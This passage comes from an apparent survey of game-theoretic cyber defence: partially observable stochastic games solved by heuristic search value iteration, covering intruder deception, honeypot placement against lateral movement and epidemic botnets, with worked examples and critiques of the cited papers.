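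Stage games become large even for a modest network. Suppose a defender of 20 hosts can wait or recover any single host, which gives 21 actions, and sees one of 10 alert levels. With 2²⁰ states, one stage game has 21 × 10 × 1,048,576 unknowns of the second kind, or about 220 million, and a trial solves two stage games at every belief it visits. If the defender could recover any combination of hosts at once, there would be more than a million actions instead of 21. Horák uses the compact beliefs mentioned earlier to avoid solving problems of this size in honeypot games.

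A discount factor close to 1 causes a different problem. In the running example, with ε unchanged and D set to half its permitted maximum, raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the longest possible trial from 51 periods to 757. It also makes D a hundred times smaller, so many more trials could end at each depth. Yet security models often need a high discount factor. If a period lasts an hour, a breach this time tomorrow has 8% of the weight of a breach now with a factor of 0.9, and 79% with a factor of 0.99.

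### Games without discounting

Some security problems have a natural end and no reason to discount. For example, a defender who wants to remove an intruder may care about the total damage until the intruder is gone, however long that takes. Without discounting (γ = 1), however, the condition on D has no solution and the permitted gap no longer grows with depth, so a trial could go on forever.

Horák first studied this problem for a single decision maker who incurs a penalty at every step until reaching a goal. The resulting algorithm, Goal-HSVI, provably converges to within ε of the best value and outperformed RTDP-Bel.

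*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (Tomášek et al., 2021) extended the approach to two players. The uninformed player incurs a cost for every transition and tries to reach a target state at the lowest total cost, while the informed player tries to maximize that cost. This version of HSVI solves a series of games with limited depth, so each search ends even though later costs are not discounted. An intrusion would fit this model if the target state were a network free of the attacker. The model would also have to give the defender a way to reach that state, because otherwise the total cost could grow without limit.

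## Deceiving an attacker who cannot see the network's true state

In the running example, the attacker sees everything and the defender has to guess. Deception usually needs the reverse, where the defender knows something about the network that the attacker can only estimate. Heuristic search value iteration also works in this case, but it tracks the belief of the attacker, who is now the uninformed player.

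### Expelling an intruder or letting them stay

Horák describes a game, developed with Quanyan Zhu and Branislav Bošanský in 2017, in which a defender chooses how to respond after an alarm reveals an intruder. The usual response is to remove the intruder at once, but the defender can instead leave them in place and feed them false data.

The network has three layers. The first holds internet-facing services, the second holds confidential databases, and the third controls physical equipment. The attacker starts outside the network. In each period, they can wait, break into the next layer, quietly copy data, or do open damage such as disabling a device. A detection system detects a break-in with probability 0.2 and copying with probability 0.1. Open damage always reveals the attacker, who then has to start again from outside.

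The defender cannot act until the system detects the attacker. In each period after that, the defender either blocks, which sends the attacker back outside, or engages, which makes copying harmless but does not stop open damage. The state consists of the attacker's layer and whether the system has detected them. The attacker knows the layer, so their belief is a single number, the probability that the system has detected them.

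The table shows the defender's loss in one period, with negative numbers for gains. The letter i stands for the number of the layer.

| Attacker's action | Not yet detected | Detected, defender engages | Detected, defender blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the next layer | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Copy data | 15i | −2 | 0 |
| Do open damage | 25i | 25i | 0 |

The defender gains a little from a break-in because it reveals the attacker's methods. Horák set the losses and detection probabilities after talking to an expert and used a discount factor of 0.95.

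The assumption that the defender knows the whole state is harmless before detection, when the defender has no decision to make. After detection, it implies that the defender can immediately reconstruct the attack from its traces, but real investigations often take longer.

### Two rules that an attacker can exploit

A defender who always blocks loses 429.375 in total. The attacker's best reply is to go straight to the third layer and copy data until the defender expels them, then start again. The defender loses 45 for each copy made before detection. An attacker who is still inside can copy with confidence, because the defender would already have expelled them if the system had detected them earlier. Each further copy has only a 0.1 probability of being detected.

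Always engaging also fails, because the attacker has less and less reason to think the data are real. An attacker who has broken into three layers knows there is a probability of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 that the system has noticed them. This probability rises to 0.54 after one copy and 0.59 after two. Under the losses in the table, the attacker's best reply is to copy twice, then disable a device and start again, and the defender loses about 325.

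If the attacker never suspected anything, they would go on copying false data forever, and a defender following the same rule would lose only about 101. More than two-thirds of the damage therefore comes from the attacker's ability to work out that they are probably being deceived. Horák contrasts the game with Legerdemain, an earlier approach that secretly manipulates critical assets and assumes the attacker will never realise it.

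### Keeping the attacker in doubt

With the optimal strategy, the defender loses 282.154, 34% less than by always blocking. The defender randomizes between engaging and blocking, and engages less often as the attacker grows more suspicious. At a given level of suspicion, the defender engages more often in the deeper layers, where the attacker has more to gain by staying.

The effect on the attacker's belief can be worked out for an attacker who keeps copying data in the third layer. Suppose that a defender who has detected them engages with probability p in each period. An attacker who is still inside one period later knows that the defender has not blocked, so their belief b changes to

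$$b' = \frac{b\,p + 0.1\,(1-b)}{b\,p + (1-b)}$$

If p is below 0.9, the belief converges to 0.1/(1 − p) as this update is repeated. If the defender always blocks (p = 0), the belief stays at 0.1. If p is 0.9 or more, the belief rises towards 1 and the attacker switches to causing open damage. In Horák's solution the belief settles at 0.4968, which implies that the defender engages about 80% of the time.

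At that belief, disabling a device and continuing to copy are each worth about 335.5 to the attacker. Disabling a device brings in 75 unless the defender blocks in that period, which has a probability of 0.1, so it brings in 67.5 on average. The chance to start again from outside adds 0.95 × 282 = 268. Copying is worth as much even though nearly half of the attackers in this position are copying false data.

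### Why knowing the strategy does not defeat it

This attacker applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows how often the defender engages. Their belief is accurate, because the system has detected about half of the attackers who hold it. They are deceived only in the sense that, because the defender randomises, they cannot tell which half they belong to and have to act the same way in both cases.

If the attacker could see whether the alarm had gone off, they would do open damage whenever the defender might engage, so the defender could do no better than block every time. Under the same rules, the loss would be about 432. Hiding whether the alarm has gone off therefore reduces the defender's loss by about 150, even against an attacker who knows every probability in the defender's strategy.

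The limit of 282 holds for any attacker, naive or not, but it depends on the defender being able to keep the secret. If false data look different from real data, the attacker can tell from a single copy which case they are in, and most of the benefit disappears.

Horák suggests that a security team could also use the time between detection and blocking to check whether a suspect is a legitimate user. Against an attacker who makes the best reply, the defender waits an average of 4.577 periods after detection before blocking. The game contains no legitimate users or false alarms, however, so it doesn't measure how much this delay would help.

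### Planning against a sample of attackers

Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception*, look for a method that can handle larger versions of this network. They want to minimise the "cost of deception", which they say depends on how much deception the defender uses and how often. But their experiments keep Horák's losses, which include no penalty for engaging, so they minimise the damage from attacks instead.

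An attacker's best action may depend on everything they have seen, so an optimal strategy can require unlimited memory. Ahmadi and colleagues restrict the attacker to a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probability of taking each action and of moving to each node. An attacker with one node reacts only to the layer they are in, while a second node lets them also remember one fact, such as whether they have already copied data.

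The exact problem is a robust mixed-integer linear program. It is "mixed-integer" because some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. The unknown $\delta_a^s$ is 1 if the defender takes action a in state s, and $c_s$ is the expected cost from state s onwards. Two constraints connect them:

$$c_s \ge C(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c_{s'} - M(1-\delta_a^s)$$

$$c_s \le C(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c_{s'} + M(1-\delta_a^s)$$

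Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $M$ is a very large number. If the defender chooses action $a$, the terms with $M$ vanish and $c_s$ must equal the cost of that action. Otherwise, $M$ makes both constraints so loose that they have no effect. "Robust" means that the solution has to allow for every attacker strategy, and there are infinitely many, which makes the program intractable in general.

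Ahmadi and colleagues use a two-stage approximation. They first treat the attacker's action probabilities as unknown parameters and search for many values that serve the attacker well. They then fix the resulting attacker strategies and choose the defender's actions to minimise the highest cost that any of those strategies causes. The second stage assumes that the defender can see the attacker's current memory node, which is part of the attacker's internal state. The paper leaves removing this assumption to future work.

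The smaller network, which has four layers by the paper's count, gave a game with 49 states. The attackers had two memory nodes. Finding 1,000 attacker strategies took 193 seconds and optimising the defence took another 217. The table shows the defender's highest expected loss against samples of different sizes.

| Network and defender | 10 attackers | 100 attackers | 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
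| 4 layers, always engage | 260.17 | 297.45 | 304.05 |
| 4 layers, always block | 246.12 | 286.19 | 341.72 |
| 4 layers, optimised | 228.64 | 256.81 | 282.22 |
| 12 layers, always engage | 277.71 | 301.46 | 313.91 |
| 12 layers, always block | 256.39 | 294.65 | 308.12 |
| 12 layers, optimised | 217.76 | 239.71 | 261.49 |

The optimised loss of 282.22 is almost identical to Horák's 282.154, and Ahmadi and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The match is probably a coincidence, because the loss shows no sign of levelling off as the sample grows. It rose by 28 when the sample grew from 10 attackers to 100, and by another 25 when it grew to 1,000.

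The figures for always blocking are stronger evidence that the sample missed the most damaging attackers. Horák's loss for this rule is 429, against 342 here, even though the attacker's best reply is simple and needs no memory. The optimised defence engages in the first two layers and then blocks. Under Horák's rules, a defender who did this in the three-layer network would lose about 393 to an attacker who heads for the third layer and copies data there.

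The 12-layer results support the same conclusion. Extra layers should not hurt the attacker, who can ignore them, yet the optimised loss is lower than in the smaller network. A maximum over a sample of attackers can understate the maximum over all attackers but never overstate it, so these losses are not guaranteed upper bounds. The optimised defence also never randomises, so it does not create the attacker's uncertainty that Horák's result depends on.

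### Informed, blind and misled attackers

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) vary what the attacker knows while keeping the network the same. The attacker is already somewhere on an attack graph, and the defender places a limited number of detectors on its nodes. A detector stops every attacker who reaches it. The defender returns at random times, and the payoff is the probability that the attacker reaches a target before the defender's next return. In the experiments, each further step succeeds with probability 2/3, so an attacker on an unguarded five-step route reaches the target 13% of the time.

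| Attacker | What they know about the detectors | How the defender plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | Exactly where they are | For the attacker's best reply |
| Blind | How many there are; they assume that every placement is equally likely | For the route that such an attacker would take |
| Belief-based | Estimates that the defender influences through deliberate leaks | For the average result over the likely estimates |

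In a small example from the paper, an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 on either of two short routes to the target, through nodes B and C, and with probability 0.35 on one long route. The defender has only one detector, so a fully informed attacker can take an unguarded short route and always has a 0.8 chance of success.

Now suppose the defender leaks signs that B is slightly more likely to be guarded. An attacker who trusts the leak goes through C, and a defender who has put the detector there stops them every time. (The paper's example has the attacker take the route they think is better guarded, which must be a slip.) The improvement from 0.8 to 0 depends entirely on the attacker trusting the leak, since an attacker who saw through it would go through B and be back at 0.8.

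Kouam and Rass do not let the defender place detectors at random, because they consider random responses hard to implement. This excludes the most reliable deception available. A defender who chose between B and C by coin toss would cut the attacker's chance to 0.4, even if the attacker knew about the coin toss. The attacker would do no better on the long route, where the chance would be 0.35.

The paper proves that planning for a distribution of beliefs never does worse on average than planning for a fully informed attacker. The proof requires the attacker's beliefs to follow the distribution that the defender intended, a condition that the plan for a fully informed attacker does not need.

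Kouam and Rass tested the method on attack graphs of two industrial robots and Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. On one robot, the MiR100, the best detector placements were identical for all three attackers. Most routes pass through a few nodes, so the defender has little to gain by hiding where the detectors are. With five detectors, the attacker succeeded with probability 0.025, compared with 0.167 when the defender guarded the shortest routes.

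In Unguard, which has 33 nodes and many parallel routes, the best placements depended on what the attacker knew. Five well-placed detectors reduced the attacker's chance of success to 0.09, compared with 0.275 when detectors guarded the shortest routes. This comparison shows the benefit of planning over a simple rule of thumb, not the benefit of deceiving the attacker. The model also assumes perfect detectors, which makes every placement look better than it would be in practice.

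False information can help a defender even when the attacker does not believe it. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker et al., 2018) models a defender who chooses how each system answers an attacker's scan. An attacker who has an exploit for one kind of web server, but knows the answers are unreliable, may have to try the exploit on every machine, which takes time and makes detection more likely.

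### When to change the deception

A deception that works at first may stop working as the attacker gathers evidence. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *When to Deceive*, study when a defender should replace one deception with another. In their model, the attacker moves along a five-step path from a web server to a critical asset and always knows their own position. The attacker cannot see the defender's mode, which is either no deception, a basic one such as a misleading banner, or a more sophisticated one such as decoy files, and updates their belief about it by Bayes' rule.

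The model has two levels. The lower level is a game between attacker and defender in which the mode stays fixed, and its solution is an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium. At the upper level, the defender has a limited number of switches and can use each deception only once. Working backward from the last stage, the defender compares the value of staying with the value of the best switch. The reward in each stage counts only while the attacker's belief in the true mode is no higher than a threshold η:

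$$U^\theta = r^\theta \quad \text{if } b(\theta) \le \eta, \qquad U^\theta = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Yang and Zhu ran 200 simulations of each strategy with attacks lasting 10 stages. With one switch available, the best plan was to start without deception and switch to the sophisticated deception at stage 1 or 2, which did better than switching to the basic deception at stage 3. With two switches, choosing the times and the order of the deceptions did better than spacing the switches evenly. Compared with strategies that never switched, well-timed deception made the attacker 25–50% less likely to reach the critical asset. The defender's advantage shrank as attacks grew longer, and with 20 stages a single basic deception could still end in a loss.

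Part of this gain would remain even if the attacker had worked out the mode, because the deceptions also slow down an attacker who recognises them. When both sides choose the right kind of effort for the mode, the attacker advances with probability 0.3 without deception, 0.2 with the basic deception and 0.1 with the sophisticated one.

The gain from timing is less certain, because Yang and Zhu calculate the attacker's strategy and beliefs as if the mode never changed, then let the defender change it. The resulting schedule is the defender's best against an attacker who does not know that a switch is planned. An attacker who expected a switch would read the same evidence differently, and might hurry to act before it happened.

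Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, extend the model and measure how long each deception lasts. They define two "windows of superiority". In one, the attacker's belief in the true mode stays below a threshold. In the other, their overall uncertainty stays above one. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\ln b(\theta)$$

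which with three modes ranges from 0 for certainty to 1.10 for complete uncertainty. The two windows can disagree. An attacker who gives the wrong mode a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.11. By the first measure the deception is working very well, and by the second it has already failed. A defender who wants the attacker to act confidently on a mistake should use the first, while one who wants the attacker to hesitate should use the second.

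The paper reports that well-timed deception raised the defender's total reward by at least 40% in simulation. In the basic model, the attacker is uncertain about the deception, rather than unaware of it as the paper says, because they start with a probability for each mode and revise it. An unaware attacker would give deception a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule could never raise. The paper also considers attackers with confirmation bias, like the biased attacker in Shinde and Doshi's simulations. A defence that relies on this bias may fail against an attacker without it.

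### Players who see different games

In all these models, the attacker knows what the possible states are. A hypergame drops this assumption and lets each player act on their own view of the game, which may omit some of the opponent's options or misjudge the opponent's preferences. An outcome can be stable even when one player is badly mistaken, as long as that player's view gives them no reason to change what they do.

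Wan, Cho and colleagues, in *Foureye*, apply this idea to an attack with six stages. Each side has eight strategies, and four of the defender's are deceptions. A player weighs each strategy by its hypergame expected utility:

$$HEU = (1-g)\,EU_{\text{belief}} + g\,EU_{\text{worst}}$$

The first term is the payoff the player expects given their beliefs about the opponent, and the second is the payoff if the opponent takes the most damaging action. The weight g is the player's uncertainty, from 0 for complete confidence to 1 for no confidence.

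Suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 from stealing a database but would lose 6 in the worst case, while further scanning is worth 1 either way. If the attacker gives the worst case weight g and the expected gain weight 1 − g, stealing is worth 10 − 16g, so they prefer to scan once g rises above about 0.56. The defender can therefore delay the theft by making the attacker less sure of the network's state, without persuading them of anything false.

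An attacker who maximises expected payoff, like the one in Horák's game, would not react this way. Only the odds matter to them, and being unsure of the odds does not deter them further. The delay in the example depends on the attacker being cautious when unsure, which is a different weakness from believing a lie. A bold attacker, or one who expects the defender to spread confusion, might go ahead with the theft.

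Wan and colleagues simulate four versions of the game, with perfect or imperfect information and with or without deception. Their metrics include how long the system survives before a security failure and how many false alarms the detection system raises. In their model, a defender who keeps attackers occupied also collects evidence that improves detection.

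## Placing decoys when the defender cannot see the attacker

A defender usually has to find an intruder before misleading or expelling them. Honeypots can reveal the intruder, but the defender has only a few and must guess which route the intruder will take. In the games below, the attacker is the informed player, as in the running example, and the relevant belief is the defender's.

### The lateral movement game

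Horák describes a game, first published in the journal *Computers & Security* in 2019, in which an intruder moves through a network towards a particular host, such as the main database. The network is a graph whose nodes are hosts. An edge from one host to another represents an attack on the second host through a particular vulnerability, and is weighted by the resources, such as time, that the attacker must spend on it. The edges never form a loop.

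The defender has a fixed number of honeypots and puts each of them on an edge, where it acts as a fake vulnerability. The game then proceeds in rounds:

1. The defender places the honeypots. The attacker, who cannot see them, chooses a path to the target from any host they already control.
2. The attacker follows the path, paying the cost of each edge and taking control of each host along the way.
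3. If there is no honeypot on the path, the attacker reaches the target and the game ends.
4. If there is one, the attacker pays a higher cost for that edge, takes the host at the end of it and stops there. Unless that host is the target, the defender, who now knows which honeypot the attacker touched, can move all the honeypots before the next round.

The attacker tries to reach the target at the lowest total undiscounted cost, and the defender tries to make that cost as high as possible.

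Honeypots in this game slow the attacker but never stop them, because even an edge with a honeypot eventually leads to a real host. The defender cannot react until the attacker touches a honeypot, and an attacker who avoids them all reaches the target in a single round. In Kouam and Rass's game, by contrast, the defender returns at random times whether or not anything has happened.

### What moving the honeypots adds

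An example with invented costs shows how much the defender gains from redeployment. An intruder on a web server wants to reach a database. The intruder can attack it directly at a cost of 20, or go through a backup machine in two steps that cost 10 each. The defender has only one honeypot, which quadruples the cost of the step where it is placed. The table shows the attacker's expected total cost.

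| Attacker's route | Honeypot on the direct edge | Honeypot between web server and backup | Honeypot between backup and database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Through the backup | 20 | 73.3 | 50 |

Of the 73.3, 40 comes from touching the honeypot and 33.3 from the next round, when the attacker holds both machines and can attack the database from either. The defender does best by putting the honeypot on the direct edge with probability 2/9 and on the edge from the backup otherwise, which gives both attacks an average loss of 33.3.

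In the first round, the defender should guard the direct edge with probability 0.47 and the first step towards the backup with probability 0.53. The attacker's average loss is then 48.2, compared with 20 without a honeypot. If the honeypot had to stay where it was after a detection, the defender could raise the average loss to at most 40. Being able to move the honeypot therefore accounts for 8.2 of the 28.2 increase.

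Placing a honeypot on the edge between the backup and the database is never worthwhile in the first round, because a honeypot one step earlier catches the same attacker while there is still time to place another.

### Counting the sets of compromised hosts

The state of the game is the set of hosts that the attacker controls. The defender learns from a detection that the attacker has reached a particular edge, but not how the attacker got there or which other hosts they control, so the defender needs a belief over these sets.

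Each additional host doubles the number of sets, so a network of n hosts has up to 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states. The attacker always controls the first host, and all sets containing the target count as one state because the game is then over.

| Hosts | States, at most | Probabilities if the defender keeps one per host |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 | 6 |
| 12 | 1,025 | 12 |
| 24 | 4,194,305 | 24 |
| 52 | About 1.1 quadrillion | 52 |

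The layout of a network can rule out some of the sets, but too few to matter in a large network. In Horák's example with six hosts, the attacker can reach 14 of the 16 sets that do not contain the target.

The players' choices also multiply. With 20 edges and three honeypots, the defender has 1,140 possible placements. Horák's figure is about 6,800 because it includes each set of three edges once for every order in which the defender might pick them. If every host connects to every later one, a network of 14 hosts has 2¹² = 4,096 routes from the first host to the last.

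### One probability per host

Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, deal with the number of states by replacing the joint belief with marginal probabilities. The marginal probability of a host is the total probability of all the sets that contain it:

$$\chi_i = \sum_{I \,\ni\, i} b(I)$$

Here $b(I)$ is the probability that the attacker controls exactly the hosts in $I$, and $\chi_i$ is the probability that the attacker controls host $i$.

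Marginals are also what a factored belief keeps, but a factored belief fills in the missing information by treating the hosts as independent. Horák and colleagues instead assume the worst. Among all the joint beliefs that fit the marginals, they let the attacker pick the one that is worst for the defender. If the matrix $A$ turns a joint belief into marginals, the compact value function satisfies

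$$\tilde V(\chi) = \min_{b \,:\, Ab = \chi} \big[H(\tilde V \circ A)\big](b)$$

where $H$ is the backup from HSVI, which solves one round as a game, and $\tilde V \circ A$ gives each joint belief the value of its marginals.

Suppose an attacker can reach a database at a cost of 10 from either of two servers, or at a cost of 40 if they hold neither. The defender thinks each server is compromised with probability 0.5. The average cost is 25 if the attacker always holds both servers or neither, and 10 if they always hold exactly one. The marginals are the same in both cases, so the compact method gives the lower value, 10. Assuming independence would give 17.5, which overstates the attacker's cost if they always hold exactly one server.

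Horák and colleagues prove that the compact value is never higher than the true one, so a defender who follows the compact solution can rely on imposing at least that cost on the attacker. However, their method loses HSVI's guarantee that no other strategy would do much better. In the example, the true value could be 25 when the computed value is 10, and the defender could not tell from the calculation.

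The lack of discounting weakens the theory further. The proofs that HSVI converges and that the compact equation has exactly one solution both require a discount factor below 1. Horák and colleagues still expect HSVI to converge because the game is essentially finite, since the attacker controls every host, including the target, after enough rounds. This is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

### Updating the marginals after a detection

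The method would save little if the defender had to rebuild the joint belief after every detection, so the calculation keeps two kinds of probabilities for the attacker's strategy: the probability of each path, and the probability that the attacker takes that path while already holding a given host. After a detection, a host may be compromised because the attacker captured it on the way to the honeypot or already held it. The host's new marginal is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases, divided by the probability of the detection.

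In one of Horák's examples, the attacker certainly controls host 1 and controls host 2 with probability 0.3. A honeypot is on the edge from host 3 to host 5. With probability 0.8, the attacker starts from host 1 and crosses that edge. With probability 0.1, they start from host 2 and pass through host 4 before crossing it, and with probability 0.1, they start from host 2 and avoid it. The honeypot therefore detects the attacker with probability 0.9.

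After a detection, the defender knows that hosts 3 and 5 are compromised. Host 4 is compromised with probability 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. The probability for host 2 falls from 0.3 to 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22, because a third of the attackers who held host 2 would have avoided the honeypot. An alarm can therefore lower the defender's suspicion of one host while confirming that others are compromised. In this example, the defender's initial marginals fit only one joint belief, so the compact method loses no information by using them.

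HSVI's upper bound also has to change. The marginals can be any combination of probabilities between 0 and 1, and covering all of them in the original way would take 2ⁿ starting points for n hosts. Horák and colleagues need only a few, because controlling an extra host never raises the attacker's cost. An upper bound for one list of marginals therefore also holds for every list in which no probability is lower.

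### Adding strategies only when they help

Smaller beliefs do not reduce the number of honeypot placements or attack paths. For these, Horák uses incremental strategy generation, also called the double-oracle method. It solves each round with a short list of options for each player and adds others only if they would improve a player's result:

1. Start with one honeypot placement and one path to the target from each host.
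2. Solve the round as if these were the only options.
3. Look for a placement outside the list that would do better against the attacker's current strategy. If there is one, add it and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, look for a path outside the list that would do better against the defender's current strategy. If there is one, add it and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when neither search finds an improvement.

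In the web server example, suppose the lists start with only the direct route and a honeypot on the first step towards the backup, so the attacker's cost is 20. The defender's search finds the honeypot on the direct edge, which raises the cost to 80. The attacker's search then finds the route through the backup. With two options each, the players reach the equilibrium cost of 48.2. A honeypot on the edge from the backup to the database would lower the cost to 35.9 against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, so the method never adds it.

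In the worst case, the lists grow until they contain every option. Horák notes that this rarely happens in practice.

The attacker's search is a mixed-integer linear program that looks for a path and a set of marginals for which the defender's claimed guarantee would fail. The defender's exact search builds up placements one honeypot at a time and discards partial placements that cannot lead to an improvement. A faster, greedy version repeatedly adds whichever honeypot seems to raise the attacker's cost most, until none are left. The greedy search may miss a good placement and leave the defender with a weaker strategy, but the guaranteed cost remains valid because the attacker's search is still exact.

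### Network sizes and running times

In the 2019 conference experiments, Horák and colleagues compared ordinary HSVI with the compact version on random networks with one honeypot. Ordinary HSVI was competitive on small networks and sometimes faster, but it ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 hosts. The compact version handled networks of 17 hosts, which can have 32,769 states, with less than 1 GB of memory.

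To measure the loss in quality, they compared the cost that the compact strategy guarantees with ordinary HSVI's upper bound on the best possible cost. Over 100 networks of each size from 5 to 10 hosts, the largest difference was 1.0%. The real loss is probably smaller, since part of this difference comes from the remaining gap between ordinary HSVI's bounds. But the comparison is possible only where ordinary HSVI still works, so it cannot confirm that the loss stays this small in the larger networks the compact method is meant for.

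Horák's later tests used random mesh networks, in which each host connects to its nearest neighbours. The tests had 100 networks for each setting and a time limit of two hours.

| Honeypots | Ordinary HSVI | Compact beliefs | Compact beliefs with incremental strategy generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved only the smallest networks (8–12 hosts) | Solved most networks | Solved every network |
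| 2 | Not tested | Failed on most networks with 18 or more hosts | Solved most networks even at 24 hosts |
| 3 | Not tested | Solved only a few networks, with up to 14 hosts | Solved nearly all networks with 14 hosts |

With two honeypots and 24 hosts, the solved games took less than 20 minutes on average, but this understates how long a typical game takes because it excludes games that reached the time limit. With four or more honeypots, the exact search for placements became too slow, but the greedy search solved most 14-host games with up to six honeypots. Where both searches finished, their guaranteed costs differed by at most 0.6%.

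Comparing the columns suggests that the two techniques solve different problems. Compact beliefs make larger networks feasible, because ordinary HSVI runs out of memory on them. Incremental strategy generation matters most when the defender has several honeypots.

### A company network

Mesh networks have relatively few edges. But in an ordinary company network, nearly every machine can talk to the web server, so an attacker on any of those machines can attack it. Horák therefore also tested a layout that a network security expert provided. The attacker starts on the internet and wants to reach a host that holds sensitive data. Each attack takes 10, 20 or 40 units of time, and a honeypot quadruples that time.

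The defender cannot replace a working server with a decoy, so every server that can be a honeypot has several identical copies. Only one copy in the network can be a honeypot at a time.

| Copies of each server | Solving time | Attacker's guaranteed minimum time | Increase over no honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 minutes | 69.4 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 99 minutes | 63.3 | 26.6% |

The larger version has 52 hosts and 504 edges and is far too large for ordinary HSVI to solve. The attacker does better in this version because a decoy among three copies is easier to avoid than one among two.

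Identical copies also slow the solver down, since it treats them as different machines. Horák suggests replacing their separate probabilities with the expected number of compromised copies, which would lose nothing because the copies are interchangeable.

The comparison is with a network that has no honeypots, so it does not show how much of the 39% comes from placing the honeypot well and moving it after a detection. A honeypot on a randomly chosen server would also delay the attacker somewhat. The model does not include any cost to the defender for running or moving a honeypot.

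Horák also simplifies the alarms by assuming that legitimate users know where the honeypots are, so anyone who touches one must be an attacker. This is plausible for a well-run decoy, but a real defender would also receive less reliable evidence from intrusion detection systems. Adding this evidence to the model, which Horák leaves to future work, would let the defender move honeypots before the attacker touches one.

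In *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues combine HSVI with a core attack graph, a smaller graph that keeps the main routes to the target and drops much of the detail. They report that this approach handles larger networks than existing methods without reducing solution quality.

### Malware that spreads like an epidemic

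Someone who builds a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices under one person's control, tries to infect as many devices as possible. The defender therefore needs to keep the number of infected devices small rather than protect one particular machine.

*A Partially Observable Stochastic Zero-sum Game for a Network Epidemic Control Problem* (Tsemogne, Hayel and colleagues, 2022) combines a POSG with the SIR model from epidemiology. Each device is susceptible, infected or removed, and a removed device can no longer catch or spread the malware. Devices can also change condition by chance. With three possible conditions per device, a network of 20 devices has 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion.

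The related *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cyber Deception Against Epidemic Botnets in Internet of Things* (2022) models a botnet spreading through internet-connected devices such as cameras. The defender places honeypots in the network to mislead the attacker and slow the spread, and the devices' owners react to the threat by protecting their own devices. The attacker knows the state of the whole network, while the defender learns only what the owners decide to do.

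An owner's decision to reset a camera is indirect evidence that it was infected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of all cameras are infected, and that in a given week 30% of owners reset an infected camera and 5% reset a clean one. The probability that a reset camera was infected is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045) = 0.4. The camera may now be clean, but the reset is a reason to put a honeypot near the devices the camera was connected to.

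Honeypots can have a larger effect on a malware epidemic than on an intruder with one target. If each infected device infects an average of 1.5 others before its owner cleans it, the botnet grows. If honeypots absorb more than a third of the infection attempts, that average falls below 1 and the botnet dies out. This simple calculation assumes that the malware spreads at random, but an attacker who can see the state of the network would choose targets that keep the infection going.

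The botnet simulations measure the peak proportion of devices infected and the time until the botnet disappears. The defender's objective in the game is to limit the proportion infected. A placement that keeps this proportion low may still let the botnet survive for a long time. For example, an infection that never exceeds 10% of devices but lasts a year has a lower peak than one that reaches 60% and is gone within a week.

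### An attacker who cannot see the defender's moves

In both 2022 games, the attacker knows the state of the network but does not observe the defender's actions. In Horák's lateral movement game, by contrast, an attacker who touches one honeypot learns where all the honeypots were.

This difference matters because an attacker who never learns where the honeypots were cannot calculate the defender's belief exactly, so the problem of beliefs about beliefs could return. Tsemogne and colleagues prove that repeated backups still converge to one value function in their game. Convergence alone does not show that the defender can find a strategy that achieves those values when the attacker is unsure what the defender believes.

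A defender who only wants a safe strategy can plan for an attacker who learns every past honeypot position, because the guarantee also holds against less informed attackers. Zheng and colleagues' doubts about hidden actions are a reason to prefer this more cautious version.

### Whether the epidemic games include patching

*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing patches, describes an earlier epidemic game by Tsemogne, Hayel, Kamhoua and Deugoué as a POSG "with both deception and patching" that HSVI solves. If that description is accurate, the game would be a rare example of one defender choosing decoys and patches together.

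The cited 2020 paper appears to cover only deception. Its title, *Partially observable stochastic games for cyber deception against network epidemic*, does not mention patches. Tsemogne's page *Research Activities* describes the doctoral research of 2019 to 2022 as defending networks with "cyber deception techniques". In the botnet game, the defender places honeypots, while device owners are responsible for protecting their devices. Jiang and colleagues may have had the owners' role in mind, since securing a device has much the same effect as patching it.

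The defender does not control those owners, though, so it never has to divide a budget between decoys and repairs. The epidemic games are therefore useful for deciding where to put honeypots, but they are weak evidence that HSVI has already solved the combined problem.

### When the attacker's view is noisy

Real attackers learn about a network by scanning it, and scans can be wrong. A more realistic model would show the attacker only a noisy version of the network's state, so that they too have to act on a belief.

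Suppose one host in five is a honeypot, and the attacker has a test that flags 80% of honeypots and 10% of real hosts. A flagged host is then a honeypot with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 2/3. An unflagged host is a honeypot with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72), or about 0.05, so an attacker who avoids flagged hosts will rarely touch a honeypot.

The defender can respond by making real hosts look fake. If the test also flagged 80% of real hosts, the attacker would learn nothing from its result, and the probability would stay at one in five. This benefit does not appear in a one-sided game where the attacker sees everything.

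When the noise is modelled, the defender does not know what the attacker's scans have shown, and so must again form beliefs about the attacker's beliefs. The defender can no longer summarise the situation with one probability per host, because the attacker's next move also depends on what they mistakenly think they have seen.

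## Choosing patches when the attacker's progress is hidden

Unlike a honeypot, which works only if the intruder touches it, a patch closes a route whether or not anyone is using it. The route worth closing depends on how far the intruder has got, which the defender has to infer from alerts. The earliest models of this inference mostly have the defender block exploits temporarily rather than apply patches, because a patch seldom becomes available during an attack.

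### Blocking exploits on an attack graph

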